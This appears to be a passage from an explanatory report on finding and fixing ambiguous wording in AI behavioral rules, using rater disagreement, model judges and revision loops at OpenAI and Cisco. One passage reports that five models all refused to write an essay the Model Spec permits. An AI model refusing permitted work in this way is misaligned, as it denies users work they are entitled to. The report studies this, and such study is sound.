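In another panel, every rater marks two of the general recommendations, but they choose different ones, so that each of the four splits 3–2 in one direction or the other:

| Kind of response | A | B | C | D | E | Split responses |
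|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal recommendation (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| General recommendation (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Explanation of terms (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both panels split on 40% of the responses. In the panel with the strict rater, E, level noise² is 0.0256, which is 40% of the system noise² of 0.064, and every split disappears if the developer removes E. In the other panel, system noise² is 0.096, level noise² is zero, and all four splits remain whichever rater the developer removes. The developer needs to talk to E about the splits in the first panel and, for the second, look more closely at how the rule treats general recommendations.

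Level noise makes up only 40% of the total, even though the panel's sole problem is one strict rater. The rest counts as pattern noise because E was stricter on some responses and not others, and could not be stricter on the two that everyone condemned. With yes-or-no labels, the grid is usually more informative than the percentages.

The percentages can also make raters look strict when they only interpret a term more broadly. Suppose A and B always count a general recommendation as advice, while C, D and E never do. A and B then mark six violations each and the others mark two. Level noise is again 40% of the total, as with the strict rater, even though the panel disagrees about what "advice" means. The two cases differ in where the extra violations fall. A strict rater marks more violations of every kind, and probably under other rules too, whereas A and B mark more only for general recommendations.

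The developer can then ask the raters to judge the split responses again after a week or so, without seeing their earlier answers. A rater who reverses verdicts on all kinds of response is probably tired or guessing. But if a rater reverses verdicts only on general recommendations, the rule may be unclear, since someone who can't work out what a rule requires may answer differently each time.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found a way to detect some of this indecision in a single sitting. They ask whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. A rater who answers yes and then no gets a score x of 1, one who answers no and then yes gets 0, and one who gives the same answer to both gets 0.5. If x̄ is the average score over all raters, the disagreement on the case is

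d = 4x̄(1 − x̄) = [average of 4x(1 − x)] + 4 × [variance of x between raters].

The average in brackets measures indecision within raters, and the variance term measures differences between them. Suppose six raters all answer that the financial-advice rule neither permits nor prohibits the remark about overpaying a mortgage. Then d is 1, its maximum, and all of it comes from indecision, which suggests a gap in the rule. If three raters answer that the rule plainly permits the remark and three that it plainly prohibits it, d is also 1, but all of it comes from differences between raters. An ordinary yes-or-no question could produce the same 3–3 split in both cases.

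### What the split cases have in common

In the panel without a strict rater, all four splits fell on the four general recommendations. If four splits landed at random among ten responses, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 210. That figure holds only if the developer chose the feature before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough features will find one that fits. A fairer test is to write new responses in pairs that differ only in the suspected feature and see whether raters disagree on the same version in each pair.

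With more data, software can suggest features to test. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from DICES, a project in which 123 people each judged whether a chatbot had responded safely in the same 350 conversations. The researchers listed features of each conversation, such as "the model changes the subject", and fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels. A rule might be that the person marks a response unsafe when two particular features occur together. The researchers then compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

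Three patterns of disagreement stood out. Some raters marked a response unsafe when only the user had written anything harmful, even though the task was to judge the model. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected when it asked follow-up questions about harmful topics. Oesterling and colleagues class the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task. They attribute the other two to the safety policy, which didn't specify whether the model could change the subject or ask such questions.

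The fitted rules alone could not have supported this distinction, because all three patterns cluster on a feature of the conversations, including the one that came from misunderstanding the task. The researchers had to compare what raters reacted to with what the instructions required. A developer can therefore use a cluster to find which part of the rule to check, but the wording there may still be fine.

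The timing of splits can also help distinguish a problem with the rule from a problem with the raters. In every batch of a collection of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) attributes this to the texts expressing criticism indirectly. When agreement fell in batches five to seven, however, confusion rose across all pairs of labels, which the paper attributes to annotators labelling on autopilot and at different times. Similarly, if raters split on general recommendations from the first week to the last, the cause is probably the rule or the responses themselves. If splits spread to every kind of response in the fourth week, the raters may need a rest.

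Disagreement that remains after the guidelines are revised may still come from the guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot items to clarify its guidelines and then had five people label every item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, and the remaining disagreement was concentrated in boundary cases. The researchers infer that unclear guidelines were not the main cause. The 1% figure is weak evidence for this, because a guideline with two readings would divide five people between two labels and hardly ever produce five different answers. Vague guidelines would also produce splits in boundary cases. The researchers may still be right that raters would split on some cases under any wording, but finding out would require trying another wording.

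A rule can also be clear on its own but cause disagreement when combined with other rules. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) separates unclear criteria from clear criteria that overlap. In its data, 44.6% of the items that matched any category matched at least two. Fixing an overlap requires a rule about which category takes precedence, and tighter definitions would not help. To find such problems in behavioral rules, the developer can ask raters for a verdict on each rule and an overall verdict. If raters agree on every rule but split on the overall verdict, the rules conflict.

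### Reasons, discussion and groups of raters

Raters' written explanations give the most direct evidence that a rule has two readings. One rater might explain a violation label with "advice includes any recommendation", while another explains the opposite label with "this isn't addressed to anyone". Both cite the rule but interpret "advice" differently. An explanation like "I saw the words 'index fund'" suggests carelessness instead, and "adults deserve straight answers" suggests that the rater is applying personal values.

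Reasons take time to collect, though, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. They have similar doubts about the reasoning that language models write out. A developer can check a stated reason by giving it to raters as an instruction. If raters given the narrow definition of "advice" all pass the index-fund response, and raters given the broad definition all fail it, then the definition decides the verdict.

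Discussion can also separate the causes of disagreement. A rater who missed a sentence will usually say so within a minute. If both raters have read everything and understand each other's reasoning but still disagree, the rule probably allows both readings. The annotators of *ToxiREX* reviewed their own disagreements in roughly this way. If two raters agree on what the rule requires but still argue, they are probably arguing about whether it is a good rule.

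Discussion suits some disagreements better than others. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured each person's own uncertainty separately from the differences between people. They added context to items where individuals were uncertain and held a deliberation for items where people differed. They tested this on ratings of word similarity and of toxic comments. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, individual uncertainty fell by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity, while differences between people fell by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other. Deliberation reduced differences less for toxicity, where people's values probably matter more than for word similarity.

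Agreement after a discussion does not prove that the rule was clear. The raters may have settled on a reading that the next panel will never hear about, or deferred to whoever spoke most confidently.

Finally, the developer can check whether different groups of raters give different judgments. In one conversation in the DICES data, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to judge this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education judged the response unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe. Such differences may come from values or knowledge, in which case the developer has to decide whose standard the rule should express before editing it.

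But groups can also disagree because of a rule's wording. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that asks for "a sense of brotherhood", an ambiguous phrase that nobody can clarify without choosing between values. A group difference might even come from training, if two teams had managers who explained the rule differently.

### Physicians who disagree about medical responses

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports something close to a large-scale noise audit. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations for testing chatbots. For part of it, 186 physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one of 34 criteria, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

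Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variation in the verdicts by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. That remainder includes real differences between responses, because some met their criterion and others did not, and the statistical model had no separate term for this. It therefore can't all be counted as disagreement.

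Consistent strictness explains little of the disagreement among the physicians. Two physicians differed on the same case about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance within cases of 0.11. After a rough correction based on the published figures, consistent strictness contributed 0.0043 of that, or about 4%. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict, lenient or variable physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

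Differences between the criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method, so rewriting the few most disputed criteria would probably have removed little of the disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no tagged uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as with no tagged uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question, as long as they know the patient's situation. A developer with these results should add context to the conversations before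 changing the criteria.

Even so, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody knows how much of the rest came from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, because no physician graded the same case twice and 94% of cases had only two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement would have nothing to do with the criteria or the conversations.

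### Fifty-six rules from Claude's constitution

A developer can use model judges, without repeat ratings, to find rules that often cause disagreement. In the survey by He and colleagues, 20 of 56 rules divided five openly available models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) on more than half of the conversations. The rules came from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. One rule requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and to fair treatment. Like the rule about humanity's benefit, it divided the judges on over 85% of the conversations.

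*Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a short version of the paper, treats the level of disagreement between judges as a sign of ambiguity. This has some justification, because the same five models judged every rule, so a generally strict model can't by itself explain why some rules divided the panel much more often than others. The models' habits of interpretation also varied by rule. He et al. told each model to read the rules broadly and then narrowly, picked out the conversations where this changed the verdict, and checked which verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five leaned toward broad readings on average, but most leaned toward narrow readings of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism.

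However, one dissenting judge is enough to make a panel non-unanimous. A single model with an eccentric reading of the equality rule could have caused most of that rule's 85% non-unanimity rate, and the published figure doesn't show whether this happened or the judges often split 3–2.

Part of the disagreement may also come from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. Under Anthropic's original rules, a judge chooses which of two responses better supports, say, freedom and equality. He and colleagues turned these into requirements on a single response, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom". A soup recipe neither recognizes nor denies anyone's right to equality, so one judge may fail it for not mentioning equality, while another may pass it because it does no harm. The adapted rule is ambiguous, and rewording a similar rule, from opposing torture to not condoning it,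 did reduce disagreement. But the original rule, which only calls for a comparison, isn't necessarily as unclear.

### Models that behave differently and judges that disagree

A developer can also look for unclear rules by comparing how trained models behave. If a specification leaves a question open, the models trained on it may have learned different answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examines both how models differ in their responses to the same request and how a panel of model judges disagrees over whether a given response complies.

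The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote user requests that made the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats, so doing the task as asked conflicts with good business judgement. Other versions of each request favored one of the two values, to put more pressure on the responding model. This produced over 410,000 scenarios.

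Twelve models responded, including five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. For each scenario and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it) and placed every response on it. The disagreement score for a scenario x and a group of models M is

D(x, M) = the larger, over the two values, of the standard deviation of the models' scores.

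Suppose five models score 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 on one value, and 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the other. The standard deviations are 1.96 and 0.40, so D, the larger of the two, is 1.96. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart.

High disagreement can have causes other than an unclear rule. The twelve models come from four companies with different aims, and even models from one company may differ because training worked better on some than on others. The researchers therefore also had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read OpenAI's whole Model Spec and judge whether the responses of the five OpenAI models complied with it. A response failed if at least two of the three judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row below covers 1,000 scenarios.

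| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The increase in scenarios with at least one failure is little evidence about the specification, because when models do opposite things, one of them will often break even a clear rule. Zhang and colleagues pay more attention to scenarios where all five models fail. If the models tried a range of approaches and the judges rejected every one, perhaps no response could have complied. In a further comparison, the share of such scenarios rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement.

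The researchers then read examples of each combination of behavior and verdict. Where models behaved differently and all failed, they found contradictions and terms open to interpretation. In some scenarios, a request might have had a legitimate research use but carried some risk, so helping went against the safety principles and refusing went against the instruction to assume the user's best intentions. In another, two models took opposite sides on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and it was unclear what an "objective point of view" would be.

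When models behaved differently but all passed, the specification seemed too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. For example, every model refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. This may be a gap in the specification, or the drafters may have been happy to leave the choice open. Sometimes a judge could not reach a verdict, which points fairly directly to the wording. For example, it was unclear whether a disclaimer made a response to a sensitive request acceptable.

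The models could also all fail in the same way. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec requires models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between this principle and factual accuracy, but a shared fault in training seems at least as likely an explanation. In a similar example in the Model Spec, the model is supposed to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. If that example also covers the vaccine essay, the models didn't learn what the specification requires.

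Shared training could explain failures in the other scenarios too, since one company trained all five models. Strict judges could also explain them. If any one of the three judges can fail a response, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Because the researchers built the scenarios around conflicts, even the 1.1% in the random sample doesn't measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use.

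Most of the rise from 1.1% to 5.1% comes from failures being more common overall in the high-disagreement sample. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random sample (1.1/23.9) and 6.2% of the high-disagreement sample (5.1/82.1). Differences in behavior seem to be a good way to find difficult requests, but someone still has to work out whether the specification made them difficult. One way is to ask an expert to write the best responses they can. If the judges pass any of them, compliance was possible and the models are at fault. If the judges reject them all, the conflict is probably in the rules.

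The disagreement between judges bears more directly on the wording, since they all read the same text and the same responses. Over 5,000 responses, Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 36.5% and o3 failed 35.5%. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of responses, and their failure rates differ by 12.6 points, so Claude must have failed about 22.5% of responses that o3 passed, and o3 must have failed about 10% that Claude passed. Extra strictness on Claude's part cannot explain those 10%, though some of them may be random inconsistency, which repeat judgements would reveal.

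The judges' written reasons suggest that many disagreements are not random. One user asked for a step-by-step breakdown of a bank's method for assessing loans, and the model gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude passed the response as education, but o3 failed it as financial advice without a disclaimer, citing the section on regulated advice. Claude was stricter in another case, where a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 found nothing false in the resulting curriculum, while Claude considered the omissions a failure of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversight.

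### Why agreement among related models proves little

The model judges in He et al. agreed on many conversations, but this doesn't show that the rules were clear in those cases. Models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so they may all interpret a sentence the same way even if people would interpret it in two ways.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far model judges share mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

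n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For the three models, this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4 judges.

An ambiguous rule may have no correct answer, but judges' readings of it could still be correlated in the same way. If each of three judges is equally likely to say yes or no, a correlation of 0.56 between their verdicts raises the chance that all three agree from 25% to 67%. A developer who relies on disagreement to find ambiguous cases would then miss two-thirds of them.

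Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Larger panels don't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and found them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators about 9% of the time.

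In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding smaller open models to six leading ones increased the independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. However, the smaller models were much less accurate, so more of their disagreement would come from mistakes.

Developers can also ask one model to play many different people. Dong and colleagues did this for 20 university speech policies, and the resulting ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from human raters. That is useful for a first look but too low to replace the humans. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked worse. The researchers designed another set of policies, some of which were meant to sound decisive but divide people in practice. The models' direct ratings put the whole set in nearly the reverse of the intended order.

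## How do people revise rules from disagreement?

Once a developer has traced a group of split cases to a rule's wording, someone has to decide what the rule should require in those cases and write it down. In the revision loops described here, software may find the cases and draft the new text, but a person makes or approves every edit.

### Instructions for crowd workers

Researchers built some of these loops for crowdsourcing, in which a client pays many strangers a few cents each to label items online. Revolt, which Chang and colleagues published in 2017, had workers explain and categorize every item they disagreed on, so the client could later label a whole category at once. This sorted the client's dataset but did not improve the instructions.

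*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) describes a system for improving the instructions. Workers label a sample under the client's first draft, and the software picks out the items with low agreement. Other workers then decide whether each of these items has one correct answer under the instructions or several. Those who see several suggest a line that would settle the answer, such as whether a toy bird counts as a bird. Those who see only one write a test question that explains it. Both tasks take about the same effort, so workers have little reason to choose dishonestly. The software groups the suggested lines by topic, and the client edits the instructions.

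Sprout discards the workers' opinions on whether a toy bird should count, because only the client can decide that. It also treats an item as ambiguous if several workers call it clear but give different answers. This is a sensible precaution for behavioral rules too, since a rater who has one reading in mind may call a rule clear without noticing another.

In one study, 11 students had 18 minutes per task to improve instructions for recognizing pictures of cars or websites about travel. Each student used Sprout for one task and sorted the items without workers' help for the other. Most preferred Sprout, though one wanted to settle on a definition before workers' comments could bias her. Two experts, who did not know which tool the students had used, rated the Sprout instructions for cars 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale. They found no difference for travel, and with so few participants,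 the difference for cars could be due to chance.

Bragg and colleagues could not measure whether workers labelled more accurately, because each student had a different idea of what should count as a car. *Prototype Tasks* provides some evidence on this from a field experiment, in which clients who revised a task after a small trial with worker feedback got better work than the original designs had produced.

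### OpenAI's policy loop and its successors

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a similar loop with a language model in place of the workers. Policy experts write a content policy and label a small number of examples to create a golden set. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then study the mismatches, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the policy where the wording was ambiguous, and repeat the test until they are satisfied. According to OpenAI, this shortened policy development from months to hours.

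GPT-4 is given only the policy's text, so a mismatch between its verdict and the experts' may reveal something the experts meant but never wrote down. A match is weaker evidence that the policy is complete, because GPT-4 may have reached the intended verdict from general ideas about harmful content that it picked up in training, and another rater might not share them. The experts also retest each draft on the same few examples, so they may end up with a policy that works only for those. The announcement gives no measurements of whether the revised policies were better.

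OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) later presented two models built for the labelling step. They take a policy and a piece of content, then output a verdict and their reasoning. An ordinary safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples, not on the policy itself, so the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. With the newer models, the developer can edit the policy and run the test again straight away.

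These models still make too many mistakes for a developer to blame the policy for every mismatch. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to match the golden labels under several policies at once. The larger of the two new models did so 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Accuracy on any single policy must be higher. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would match all five about 47% of the time. Even at a 14% error rate, an expert who rewrote the policy after every mismatch would rewrite a good deal of clear text.

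OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from the policy. The labels may contain distinctions that nobody has put into words, or the model may apply the policy badly.

### When the public dislikes a rule

OpenAI has also used disagreement with the public to revise its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

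The participants were giving their own preferences, not judging whether a response broke a rule, so an objection to the Model Spec did not necessarily mean that its wording was unclear. OpenAI therefore sorted the proposed edits into clarifications, where the Model Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted but the text allowed another interpretation, and changes of principle, where the principles did not support it. Suppose most people prefer the answer "Index fund" to a polite refusal. If the developer meant to allow such answers, the rule on financial advice needs clearer wording. If the developer meant to forbid them, clearer wording would only make the model refuse more reliably, and the developer has to decide whether to keep the rule.

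The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking understood the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation. That could make the public seem to agree with the Model Spec more than it does.

In one version of the process, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported the edits. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but an automated version that OpenAI also tested missed this. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They had to consider risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not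 check the final proposals with the participants, so it cannot be sure that it understood their views correctly.

Public input is only one source of edits. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company reports that staff can often reach consensus once they have written down the tradeoff precisely enough.

### Cisco's loop for moderation rules

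Berlin and Swanda describe in unusual detail a loop in which models search for unclear passages and a person approves the repairs. In Cisco's moderation system, each category of harmful content has its own document, which they call a constitution.

The harassment document is over 300 lines long. It counts a conversation as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and behavior that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The rest lists inclusions and exclusions, boundaries with other categories, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Berlin and Swanda assembled such documents from a public definition, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt in the moderation software. These sources contradicted one another, for instance on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance was harassment. The team debated each contradiction and recorded a ruling.

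To test a document, models from different vendors label 200 to 300 conversations from ordinary use. When they disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the document, diagnoses the ambiguity and drafts a patch, a specific replacement for the old text. A person accepts, modifies or rejects it. The models then label the same conversations again, which shows whether the patch resolved the disagreement or caused a regression, a new error in a case that the old text handled correctly. The software also compares the documents for different categories, looking for cases that more than one document covers or that none does.

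The harassment rule is an example of what several rounds of revision can achieve. Its first version, from February 2025, excluded political criticism of public figures. That version missed 26 conversations in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Seventeen were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians, and six involved generic targets, such as "bully a child". All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment.

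Later patches were narrow. One established that a threat quoted in a news report is not harassing content. Another established that a user who supplies a threat and asks the model to refine it shows harassing intent. By version 1.5, the share of harassment cases missed had fallen from 65% to 48%, and the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 1.2%. The improvement was small, since the published rates imply about 40 harassment cases in the set, of which version 1.5 caught roughly seven more.

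### How well the Cisco documents worked

Berlin and Swanda tested their current documents on HarmBench and on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They say they used neither for revision, but they also analyzed the HarmBench errors from the first version of the harassment document. It would help to know whether the editors saw that analysis before writing later versions.

Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), all with the full documents, judged the user's intent in HarmBench conversations. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the three members of each group did not all agree.

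| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

HarmBench supplied only 392 conversations, so the difference for harassment is about two conversations. The difference for non-violent crime is much larger, with about 118 splits among the people and 33 among the models. But around 100 of the 392 conversations were requests like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag these requests. If the one who did was among the three people in the comparison, piracy could account for most of their 118 splits. A short reminder about piracy might then have removed much of the difference between the people and the models.

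The piracy cases also show why a developer should not revise a rule every time human annotators disagree. The document already contained the answer, and another sentence about piracy would have made it longer without making the annotators read it. The hate-speech document, in contrast, did have a gap. One of the four annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the Armenian genocide's death toll was grossly inflated, but the document covered only the glorification of hate, not genocide denial.

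On WildChat, Berlin and Swanda compared each full document with a one-paragraph definition of the same category, across five models, three categories and separate labels for intent and content. Disagreement was lower with the full document in all 30 comparisons, by a median factor of just over five and in one case by only 1.5. The biggest improvement was for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose disagreements with Opus over harassing intent fell from 22.9 per 1,000 conversations to 0.4, a factor of 57. The median is a better guide to what another developer might expect.

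This test compares a short text with a long one, so it is weak evidence about the revision loop. An expert who wrote 300 careful lines without looking at cases where raters disagreed might have done just as well. The direct evidence for the loop is the change between the harassment versions, which is based on about 40 positive cases.

Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini still disagreed 191 times on WildChat when given the full documents. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most were truly ambiguous cases, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. More than 30 of the 191 involved roleplay aimed at real people.

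Cisco's blog post on the study presents every remaining disagreement as a sign that a specific sentence is ambiguous or incomplete, but in the paper Berlin and Swanda write that some disagreements reveal no gap and that some drafted patches mislead the reviewers. Cisco sells a moderation product and is moving all its categories to this method, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It has not released the documents, so outsiders cannot check them. The study also had only four annotators and labelled each conversation once per model and definition, so some splits between models may be random.

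Berlin and Swanda argue that people cannot keep a 300-line document in mind and fall back on intuition, so they propose that models do the labelling instead. According to Cisco, the expert who reviews the patches does not have to remember the full document either. But a reviewer who sees only one passage may approve a patch that contradicts another passage. In the harassment revisions, a minority of patches conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections, and the reviewer had to correct or discard them.

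### One round with the financial-advice rule

In an invented round of revision, five raters judge 40 responses against Sparrow's rule "Do not offer financial advice", whose parenthetical note allows general questions about investment. They disagree on 13. The rule's owner, the person responsible for what it means, reads those 13 along with the raters' reasons.

Seven of the splits concern general recommendations such as "For most people in their thirties, an index fund beats picking shares." The raters' reasons show that some read "advice" narrowly, as a recommendation fitted to one person's situation, while others read it broadly. Four more splits concern mortgages and other borrowing, which the rule doesn't mention. The remaining two look like careless mistakes.

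The owner should choose a reading before counting how many raters held each one, because the more popular reading isn't necessarily the one the company needs. The choice depends on why the rule exists. If the company worries about recommendations that ignore a user's debts or income, the narrow reading is enough. If it wants to avoid any appearance of promoting investments, it needs the broad one. Suppose the owner chooses the narrow reading, decides to treat borrowing like investment, and writes this draft:

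> Do not base a financial recommendation on the user's circumstances. This includes recommendations that mention facts the user has given, and recommendations for a group that those facts describe. You may make general statements about investing, saving and borrowing.

The second sentence also sets a cutoff for the narrow reading. If a user has mentioned renting a flat and having a steady job, a recommendation for "people who rent and have steady pay" now violates the rule, even if it ignores everything else about the user.

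The owner adds two examples with the same response, the remark about people in their thirties. In the compliant example, the user asks how index funds work and gives no personal details. In the violating example, the user asks the same question but also says, "I'm 34." Only the stated age differs, so raters can see that the verdict depends on it.

Five new raters who have not heard the rule discussed then judge the same 40 responses. The table shows how many responses of each kind the raters disagreed on, and includes results from a further retest with a second draft.

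| Kind of response | Responses | Old wording | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation that mentions the user's circumstances | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare choice, such as "Index fund" | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| General recommendation about investing | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| General recommendation about borrowing | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation of terms | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All responses | 40 | 13 | 4 | 2 |

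The first draft reduces the splits from 13 to 4, but it damages a part of the rule that used to work. When a user writes "Index fund or shares? Just pick one," the answer "Index fund" mentions none of the user's circumstances. Under the old wording, all the raters called four such answers violations. Under the draft, they split on three and agree that the fourth is allowed, which the owner never intended.

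Counting disagreements would miss that last case, because the raters agree on it. The owner can catch it by deciding the intended verdict for every response before the retest, then comparing the raters' answers with those verdicts. The second draft fixes the problem by adding, "It also includes choosing an option for a user who asks what to do with their own money."

The owner should then test the second draft on new responses, since both drafts were based on these 40. Labels from before the edit also need review, because raters gave them under a different rule.

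### Choosing the kind of edit

A new definition affects every case under a rule, so it can settle many splits at once, but it can also cause the most damage. Berlin and Swanda's annotators split two to two on a request for a convincing bomb threat aimed at nobody in particular. Their requirement of a real target settles that case, but in the first version it is probably also why the models passed requests about how to "bully a child".

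Exceptions are narrower and easier to retest. Berlin and Swanda attribute the drop in disagreement on WildChat to explicit exclusions, such as those for fiction without a real target and for hostility toward an AI. But exceptions only help if raters apply them. When the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, Nano had flagged the conversation 93% of the time, often because it responded to a harmful keyword and did not apply the exclusion that followed. Exceptions can also conflict with other provisions. More than 20 of the 191 remaining disagreements involved a conflict between a rule about slurs and an exclusion for educational material.

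An example settles one case, and raters have to work out which other cases it covers. Cisco's document on non-violent crime lists "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information. When a user asked "how do people smoke meth?", Opus treated the question the same way, while GPT-5.4 flagged it as enabling drug use. The questions have the same form, but the second concerns something more serious, and the example doesn't show whether that matters. A sentence explaining the verdict would have helped. OpenAI uses relatively few examples in its Model Spec and tries to leave out distracting details. The examples are mostly hard prompts near a boundary, with one compliant and one violating response.

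When two rules conflict, the owner needs to state which one takes priority. The Model Spec notes that its rule against lying may conflict with its rule about being warm, and says the assistant should be polite but not tell white lies. This is more useful than a ranking alone because it describes what the assistant may still do. The financial-advice rule needs similar guidance for users who say "Just pick one," since Sparrow must also clearly address the user's query. The owner could add, "If this rule prevents a direct answer, say so and explain how the options differ."

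A general instruction for doubtful cases is less likely to help. Berlin and Swanda gave each document a level of conservatism. At the "high" level, raters were to flag harassment only when every required element was unambiguously present. The models still resolved the same edge cases differently, apparently because their initial suspicion of the user differed.

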